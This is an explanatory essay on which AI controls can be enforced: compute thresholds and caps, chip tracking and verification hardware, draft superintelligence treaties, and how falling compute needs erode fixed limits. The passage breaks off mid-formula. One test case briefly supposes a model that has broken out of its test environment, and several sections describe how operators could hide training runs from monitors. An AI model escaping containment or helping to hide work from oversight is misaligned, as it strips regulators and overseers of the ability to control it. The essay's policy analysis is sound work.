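# What enforceable AI controls can and cannot decide as capabilities grow

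## What makes a control on AI enforceable

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, licences, export restrictions, technical standards and voluntary guidance. Some of these make a company act against its wishes, while others only describe good conduct. A control is enforceable if an outsider can observe a breach, attribute it to someone, prove it and punish it.

Three kinds of control on AI come close to meeting that definition. A compute limit imposes legal duties, or a ban, according to how much computing goes into a system. A provenance check tests where a piece of content, a training dataset or a model came from. A licence is revocable permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Each control settles only some decisions, and which ones it settles changes as AI systems become more capable.

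### Training, weights, inference and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network and gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the code and methods, including the network's design) and computing power, or compute. Skilled people are also needed to combine these inputs.

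A model's weights are the internal numbers set by training. They are stored in a very large computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. A developer can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weights. It can also keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or use the model only inside the company.

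Inference means running a trained model to compute answers to users' questions. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues. But popular models run in many copies at once, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its AI workload. Training and inference also look different from outside. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster serving customers exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

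Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total number of operations measures the work done in a training run, while operations per second meas ​ure a machine's speed. A training run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second a million seconds, or about twelve days, at full speed and longer in practice. Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model trained with that much compute in February 2024. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a blog summary of that report.

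### Four conditions

A speed limit is fully enforceable. A camera observes the breach by measuring a car at 70 in a zone marked 50, and the number plate attributes it to a registered keeper. A court accepts the reading as proof because the camera has been calibrated and the driver's lawyer may inspect the record. A fine follows. If any one of these four steps were missing, the limit would only be advisory. If cars had no plates, for example, the camera would still record breaches, but nobody could attribute them to a keeper.

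Proof is a separate condition from observation because the party that must be convinced may distrust the observer. That party is usually a judge within a country and a rival government between countries, where the task is called verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into confirming that a developer's declarations are true and confirming that the developer has no large undeclared uses of compute. The paper also borrows from nuclear inspection the idea that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself, so that a party gains little by blocking inspectors.

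The instruction "develop AI responsibly" is unenforceable because an observer can't determine whether a company has followed it, and the other conditions for enforceability depend on that. Two competent engineers could watch the same laboratory for a year and disagree about whether it complied. For example, one company might drop a safety test because the test is uninformative and another might drop it to save a week, but an observer would see the same action in both cases.

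Adding detail does not make a control enforceable. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, and note that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than a binding law and still carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is an intermediate case. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties on private firms. A Japanese official may observe a failing, attribute it to a company and document it, but the consequence is publicity, which some companies fear much more than others. Prabhakar and colleagues score only what policies provide on paper, so even a high score would not show that anyone has ever paid a fine.

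### Rules, standards and proxies

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a legal command a rule if lawmakers decide what it requires before people act, and a standard if a court decides afterwards. "No faster than 50" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a judge works out what was reasonable after a crash. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats timing separately from detail, so both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

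"Develop AI responsibly" could be enforced as a standard if a statute adopted it and a court could penalise breaches. A judge would then decide what it required after something had gone wrong, as courts already do with reasonable care in negligence law. On cost alone, a standard might even be better than a rule. Lawmakers pay to work out a rule once, however many people it governs, whereas somebody has to pay to work out what a standard requires in each case. Rules are therefore worth their cost where the same act recurs very often, and Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations at the frontier of AI, where developers build the most capable general-purpose models.

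A standard enforced through the courts works only after harm has happened, and only if somebody is left to sue and the defendant can pay. Heim and colleagues would use compute controls only where intervention in advance is justified, such as when the harm could be so large that no actor could compensate for it afterwards. Licensing partly solves the timing problem, because an official can apply a loosely worded test to a particular project before it goes ahead.

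A rule that applies before harm occurs needs something to measure, and nobody can yet measure danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that current techniques for examining the inner workings of frontier models cannot reliably verify those workings to anyone else. Regulators therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that they regulate in place of danger. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. A sober driver doing 80 on an empty motorway breaks the limit but endangers hardly anyone, while a driver texting at 45 complies. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it covers harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones, and every proxy is both to some degree.

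Compute limits use training compute as a proxy for danger because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Sastry and colleagues call compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and a capable model is not necessarily a harmful one. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, which Heim and colleagues put at two orders of magnitude below models like GPT-4. A limit set for chatbots would miss a dangerous specialist model trained with that little compute, but a limit low enough to catch it would also cover many harmless models. The proxy can also become less accurate over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Baker and colleagues note that even if an inspector proves beyond doubt that a model stayed under a compute limit, it takes a separate analysis to show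 that the limit serves its purpose.

### Why compute suits enforcement

If compute is such a rough proxy, a government might prefer to regulate another input to a model, or the finished model. Sastry and colleagues, whose paper is the usual starting point for the argument, graded the candidates on four properties: whether outsiders can find them (detectability), whether someone can keep others from using them (excludability), whether they can be measured (quantifiability), and how few suppliers they have.

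| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The grades are the authors' judgements, but the reasons for them are concrete and match the four conditions of enforceability fairly well.

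Large-scale AI training can be observed because the hardware it needs is bulky. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the field uses as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling plant is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, as it comes from a single open-source classifier that found every facility above it and missed all four below. Finding a data centre also doesn't establish that it is training AI, since most data centres host work that has nothing to do with AI. As Sastry and colleagues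 note, identifying a training run would require the owner to monitor and report what the machines are doing.

Attributing AI chips to their owners depends on the small number of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Sales therefore leave a trail. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be better tracking than most contraband gets, but a million chips is still enough for a very large hidden cluster. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't always identify who uses them, since many developers rent. The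 UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent in another jurisdiction if the rules at home become inconvenient.

Limits on compute are easier to verify because compute can be expressed as a number. Chips have rated speeds, so two parties who distrust each other can each multiply the number of chips by their speed and hours of use, then compare results. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts don't reliably predict what a scientist will do next, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track people's thinking.

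Yet proof is currently the weakest part of the case for compute, at least between rival states. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip has done, but Baker and colleagues recount how a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's certified security module in 2020. They would add separate monitoring devices, such as network taps and power sensors, but many of these technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that some experts thought hardware verification between states could reach production scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. A regulator has an easier time with a domestic company because it can demand the logs and penalise a refusal.

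Chips are excludable, which makes punishment possible. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect that customer. Nobody can cut off access to data and algorithms this way once they are public. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method that anyone could copy. Even with chips, the power to disconnect a violator is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and say they do not specify what response would follow or what would deter the next violator.

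The properties that make compute governable also make it open to abuse. Heim and two colleagues, who all co-wrote the longer paper, warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and conclude that "some things are better ungoverned." Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing from the controls. This is sensible, but it means governments would choose not to monitor small facilities, where detection is already difficult.

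### How far a control reaches

The reach of a control is the set of decisions it can change, and it comes in three grades.

A control reaches a decision directly when the decision itself breaks the rule. For example, driving at 70 in a 50 zone is an offence, and a speed camera records the offence as it happens.

When outsiders cannot see a decision, a control can still reach it through a proxy or a procedure that they can see. Roadside cameras cannot detect tiredness, for example, so the law makes lorry drivers record their hours at the wheel and stop after a set number. This limit still lets some tired drivers continue and makes some rested ones stop. For AI, the proxy may be a quantity such as compute, and the procedure may be a report, a test or an application for approval that the developer must complete. Such a procedure can change the developer's decision but does not determine it.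 A developer that has to file a safety assessment and wait a month may find a fault in that time, but it may also go ahead exactly as planned.

Some decisions are outside a control's scope. Traffic law, for example, does not regulate which relative a driver visits, and better cameras would not change that.

### Seven test decisions

The following seven decisions illustrate these distinctions, starting with a quantity that a meter can measure and ending with a judgement about the risks some people may impose on others.

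1. A developer starts a training run of 10^26 operations. The run occupies a large data centre, draws power that somebody has to supply, and has a size that the developer must estimate beforehand in order to book the machines.

2. A developer trains an equally able model with a tenth of the compute. Users of the two finished models would notice no difference in what they can do. The operation counts differ by a factor of ten.

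3. A developer with a finished model releases its weights, or puts the model to work inside the company. Release creates copies that nobody can recall. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of its model, can go ahead with no customer, no product and no announcement.

4. Someone publishes a synthetic video, meaning one that an AI system generated, of an event that never took place. Or a company trains its model on the outputs of another firm's model. In both cases the dispute is about origin: where the clip came from, or where the training text did.

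5. A developer resumes training after a serious incident, for instance after a model has broken out of its test environment. Somebody has to judge whether the fault is gone, and the people who know most about it work for the company that loses money every day the machines stand idle.

6. A research team pursues a more efficient learning method rather than safety research. The work may begin with a few people, a whiteboard and some small experiments. If it succeeds, everyone who learns of the method needs less compute than before.

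7. Somebody accepts a given chance of catastrophe on the public's behalf. Suppose that every expert agreed on the figure, one in a thousand, say. The figure would not tell anyone who may say yes for the people who bear the risk. That is a question of legitimacy, the right of a body to make a binding decision as distinct from its power to enforce one.

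## Compute thresholds and compute caps

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a training run brings the developer legal duties, such as testing the model and reporting accidents, but may continue. A compute cap is a limit that the run may not exceed. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted thresholds, while caps on training exist only as proposals. These terms are not used consistently. The most detailed draft treaty, for example, calls its cap a "Strict Threshold", so two numbers can be compared only when it is clear what happens above each.

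### Four thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold of the four. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as a presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a model below it if it judges that model equally capable.

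The American lines are ten times higher.

| | Line (operations) | Status, end of November 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework |
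| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning | Bill before the House | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours; large developers owe more |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the American threshold national. Its basic duties would apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and further duties would depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a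 current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners, offices and contact people. It need not mention the planned training run, and the provision gives the official who receives it no power to refuse, so the requirement falls short of a licence. Breaches of the reporting duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill may never become law in this form. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, but have not released the new text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A rival House bill would set its threshold in dollars rather than operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*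 (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if they also earn enough revenue.

Legislators expected these thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold under Article 51(3) of the Act, although Ansari notes that the article contains no formula for doing so. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and some researchers have already recommended raising the European one to 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but never lower it. This is sensible if the main problem is that more harmless models exceed the threshold, but if better methods produce dangerous models below it, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

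### Counting the operations

Nobody needs to count a training run's operations one by one. Engineers estimate them with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, also called weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. It uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

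Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. Meta could have stayed below the European threshold by stopping at about 4 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass the American one.

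The formula suits a conventional model on its first pass through the data. It needs adjusting for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It also leaves out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights according to a score, because it doesn't count the compute used to generate the attempts. A regulator therefore has to define which compute counts, and existing definitions differ a good deal.

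The FRONTIER Act would count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a far wider definition in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay on limiting advanced AI. He would count every computation that could have changed the finished model, including work on the data and the training of any other model that helped to produce it. If a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 4 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small "student" model with 10^25, the student counts as 4.1 × 10^26 under Aguirre's rule. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention teachers, so the student would probably count as 10^25 and fall outside the law, although the teacher would still be covered. Aguirre's rule also has a gap,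 because it doesn't count models that a person tries and discards.

The bigger weakness is that developers count their own compute, which more careful definitions would not fix. Ansari examined the EU's AI Act, the UK's voluntary testing arrangements and the 2023 US reporting order (which the government revoked in January 2025), and found that none included an independent technical way to check the reported figure or confirm that a developer had reported every run. This may be tolerable in a domestic law, because the regulator can demand the logs. But caps are mainly proposed for rival governments, which cannot demand logs from each other.

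### Two proposals for a cap

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This research organisation expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence.

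MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, require monitoring of runs above 10^22, and limit post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run, to 10^23. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. An owner of Llama 3.1 405B could thus improve it with runs of at most about 0.3% of its original training compute.

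The treaty would work like a licensing system for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would require a government to report each run to a new international agency before it starts, submit all the training code and an estimate of the operations, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend its review repeatedly. It could also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Developers would need no approval for runs below 10^22 operations.

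These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weights models from 2025, used roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so both would have been illegal. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars, and concedes that today's far larger frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to it. It argues for a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also expects any treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with the same compute.

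The argument supports caution, but not 10^24 in particular. Someone who knows nothing about how much compute is dangerous has no reason to think 10^24 operations is safe either, and MIRI accepts this, calling its own number a gamble. A reader who replied to MIRI's explanation thought superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day and no inspectorate could police. The reader concluded that governments should plan around what they can enforce. MIRI's number is partly a compromise of this kind, although MIRI says it gave ease of monitoring little weight.

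The treaty backs its cap on training with a cap on hardware. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored site, so an unmonitored building could hold two standard eight-chip H100 servers but not three. The rule also covers chips in different places if their owner networks them to work together.

The hardware limit is meant to make the training limit hard to break in secret. One H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them perform 1.58 × 10^16. At full speed they would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 731 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the rated speed, which stretches the two times to 18 days and five years. The same arithmetic for larger clusters, again at 40%, gives the following times:

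| H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 14 minutes | 1 day | 3 months |

The 16-chip limit works if people obey it, since few covert projects would wait the five years needed to break the compute cap with 16 chips. But a hundred hidden chips would break the cap within a year, and a thousand within a month. The satellite method that Koopmanschap and Barten describe works only for about 10,000 chips or more, and MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This is a good argument for a cap near the frontier, but it is much weaker when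 a hundred chips are enough to break the cap.

At the other end of the range, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. It would also prohibit running an AI at more than 10^20 operations per second, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit is included because a cap on training alone would let developers use unlimited compute to run the models they have trained.

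He imagines the United States moving first. The president would ask every company that operates in the country or uses American-made chips to stop planning runs above the cap, and would tell other governments that the pause may end if they refuse to follow. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25. Chipmakers would have to build in a check that makes any fast cluster above 10^18 operations per second, roughly 1,000 H100s, get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. An international agency would later take over the monitoring and could lower the caps as methods improve, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

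A training run at Aguirre's cap needs an enormous facility, so inspectors would have few places to watch and ordinary researchers would be unaffected. But a cap this high is riskier, because it assumes that nothing trained with 9 × 10^26 operations will be catastrophic. His speed limit also has a measurement problem, because for a network running steadily he equates the speed of the AI with the speed of the whole cluster. A hundred thousand chips answering unrelated questions from millions of customers would therefore count the same as a hundred thousand working together on one problem, though only the latter resembles what he fears.

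### From the chip factory to the workload

To enforce either cap, somebody has to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware controls that people have proposed for this and rated how ready each one is. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and where sources disagreed he took the more cautious view. The main ones, in the order in which a chip would meet them, are:

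| Stage | Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Limits on chipmaking equipment, monitoring of factories | Deployable now |
| Sale and shipping | Export controls, analysis of trade data | Deployable now |
| Sale and shipping | Registry of individual chips, location checks by software | Near-term |
| Data centre | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring | Deployable now |
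| Data centre | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Workload | Recognising training runs when the operator cooperates | Deployable now |
| Workload | Recognising training runs that the operator disguises | Near-term |
| Workload | Counters on the chip, proof of training, remote off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Workload | Joint approval of a run by several governments, through cryptographic keys | Speculative |

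The early stages look strong because so few companies make advanced chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and track it until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This advantage depends on the industry staying concentrated, and China is investing heavily to stop relying on foreign suppliers. Ansari therefore thinks governments have limited time to impose requirements on chipmakers.

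Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a rule applied at the point of sale cannot by itself show where a chip goes next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress are now pushing for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill. Whether or not the allegations are true, they would be easier to investigate if the chips' locations could be checked remotely.

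A location check can limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that only it holds. Suppose the answer reaches a server in Singapore 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out China. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The remaining risk is that the owner extracts the key and installs it in a decoy near the server. H100s already contain secure hardware that could sign the answers. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. That is very cheap compared with most measures in this field, and the check is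 probably the most useful single addition to chip tracking, although it cannot show what the chip is doing.

A cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Regulators can use those records today, but each company's records cover only its own customers. A customer can hide a large run by splitting it among several providers, and a developer with its own chips has no provider at all. Ansari notes that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, could in principle have presented it as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less communication, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models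 are small, so the approach threatens a cap of 10^24 operations much sooner than one of 10^27, and it is unclear whether it can keep up with the frontier.

Electricity use is another clue, but a weather simulation also draws a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring electricity use would raise a false alarm.

The last stage is the hardest. Software can already recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Even at that accuracy, false alarms can outnumber real detections. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training runs and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time, it will flag 19 of the 20 along with 49 other jobs. An inspector could sort those out by hand. But nobody was trying to disguise a run in the tests, and researchers have not systematically measured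 how the software performs when an operator does.

A counter on the chip would be better evidence. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began today, useful coverage would arrive between 2032 and 2034. Proof of training is at the same stage. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used, and an inspector reruns a few short stretches to check that the results match. This would confirm the size of a declared run but would not detect an undeclared one.

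Off-switches would go further by making the chip enforce the rule. In one design, the chip drops to 1% of its normal speed unless its owner keeps renewing a digital licence. The engineering is difficult, and the politics may be harder, because every country that buys such chips would give whoever issues the licences some control over its computing supply. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds alone.

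MIRI's treaty can start without most of this equipment. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate the chips, move large clusters into monitored facilities, and at first station inspectors there with physical access to the hardware. Inspection is labour-intensive but requires no new technology. The hardware also doesn't have to be perfectly tamper-proof. Ansari argues that a government with a good laboratory could alter a single chip, but that altering thousands one at a time is implausible, so it is enough if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. A flaw planted during design or manufacture is more worrying, since it would spread to every chip.

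On this evidence, governments could enforce a cap on large runs in declared facilities fairly soon, if the owners admit inspectors. They could not yet enforce one against a capable state that keeps a few hundred chips undeclared.

### Banning superintelligence instead

Compute limits address superintelligence only indirectly, and some politicians would rather ban it outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed such a ban, and Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. A ban defined by outcome doesn't go out of date when methods improve, doesn't restrict the harmless models that a low compute cap would cover, and is easy for voters to understand.

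A ban that defines superintelligence by its capabilities fails the first condition of enforceability, observation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a superintelligence for legal purposes as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot test for that. Milder definitions, such as an AI that outperforms experts at every cognitive task, are easier to test, but only on a model that already exists. Before a training run, neither the developer nor a court asked to stop it would know whether it was a crime. Courts that apply a standard wait until harm has occurred, which would not work if the harm were the destruction of humanity.

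Prosecutors could try to prove intent instead. Several AI companies say openly that they want to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, and a company that kept saying so after a ban would give prosecutors evidence. Prosecuting on intent would probably change how companies recruit and raise money, which might slow them down, but companies would also learn to describe the same work as building "advanced assistants".

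Arms control suggests a better way to use an outcome ban. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans an outcome, the acquisition of nuclear weapons by most countries, but its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. MIRI modelled its treaty's central promise on that treaty, and its definitions also tie the outcome to something measurable. If a developer trains above the limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model could have become. The outcome explains why the rule exists and what negotiators should consider when they change the number, but regulators enforce the number. A ban on superintelligence without a measurable precursor would be a statement of policy, perhaps a valuable one, until a regulator set a measurable limit.

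### Starting a run of 10^26 operations

The first test decision, to start a training run of 10^26 operations, is among the most visible decisions in AI. At 40% of their rated speed, 30,000 H100s would take about three months to complete the run and would draw some 37 megawatts, not counting cooling. To stay below the 10,000 chips at which satellite detection becomes reliable, a developer would need ten months, or eight years with 1,000 chips.

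A compute threshold imposes procedural duties on a developer but leaves it free to train the model. In Europe, the developer must notify the Commission and take on testing and reporting duties, and then it can train. The American thresholds apply only to runs of more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that stopped at exactly 10^26 would be exempt until it fine-tuned the model. A developer that exceeds the threshold can still start a run if it files the required documents and publishes the required reports.

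A cap directly determines whether a run is allowed. MIRI's cap would forbid this run, which is a hundred times its limit, while Aguirre's would allow it once the developer had registered it. A government could enforce either cap within its own country using existing tools, because it can find the building, identify the owner, demand the logs and cut off the chips. The logs matter most when a run is close to the limit, because an outside observer could tell only that the same 30,000 chips had performed up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations in those three months. The actual number depends on how heavily the developer used them.

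Rival governments could see each other's data centres, but without inspectors in the building, each would have to trust the other's account of what happened inside. A treaty with a cap at 10^26 would therefore depend on the parties admitting inspectors, at least until most of the world's chips have secure counters.

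## How falling compute needs weaken a fixed limit

A statute can fix a limit at 10^26 operations, but it cannot fix how capable a model developers can train with them. Critics of compute limits build a short argument on this:

1. A compute limit restrains danger only if dangerous capability needs more compute than the limit allows.
2. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year.
3. Therefore a fixed limit restrains less each year.

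Few people deny that the requirement falls, but estimates of how fast differ by a factor of twenty. The opening premise is harder to test because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds the practical condition that advanced models must also need clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor. Better methods weaken both conditions, since a run with fewer operations also needs fewer chips.

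### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this fall in compute needs "algorithmic progress", although better training data accounts for part of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. To estimate a yearly rate of progress, researchers need the release date, training compute and measured ability of many models.

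The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for pre-training, the large initial training run, fell about threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated with later data, runs from 1.5 to 64. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly fall with their main method, and tenfold and twentyfold falls with two others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more figures near the bottom of the range. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

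MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Its author, Aaron Scher, compared models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages their scores on ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). For each score level, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The yearly fall ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000, depending on the score level. The median is 16, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement is just under 60.

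A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which later developers could easily match with less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. However, the commenter's own forecast for the following year, on the same index, was a roughly 13-fold fall in the compute needed, which is close to Scher's median.

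Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies. Its author, who worked on some of them, guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That is probably the best single estimate available, though the author admits that it might change from one day to the next.

If the requirement falls r-fold each year, a k-fold fall takes log k ÷ log r years:

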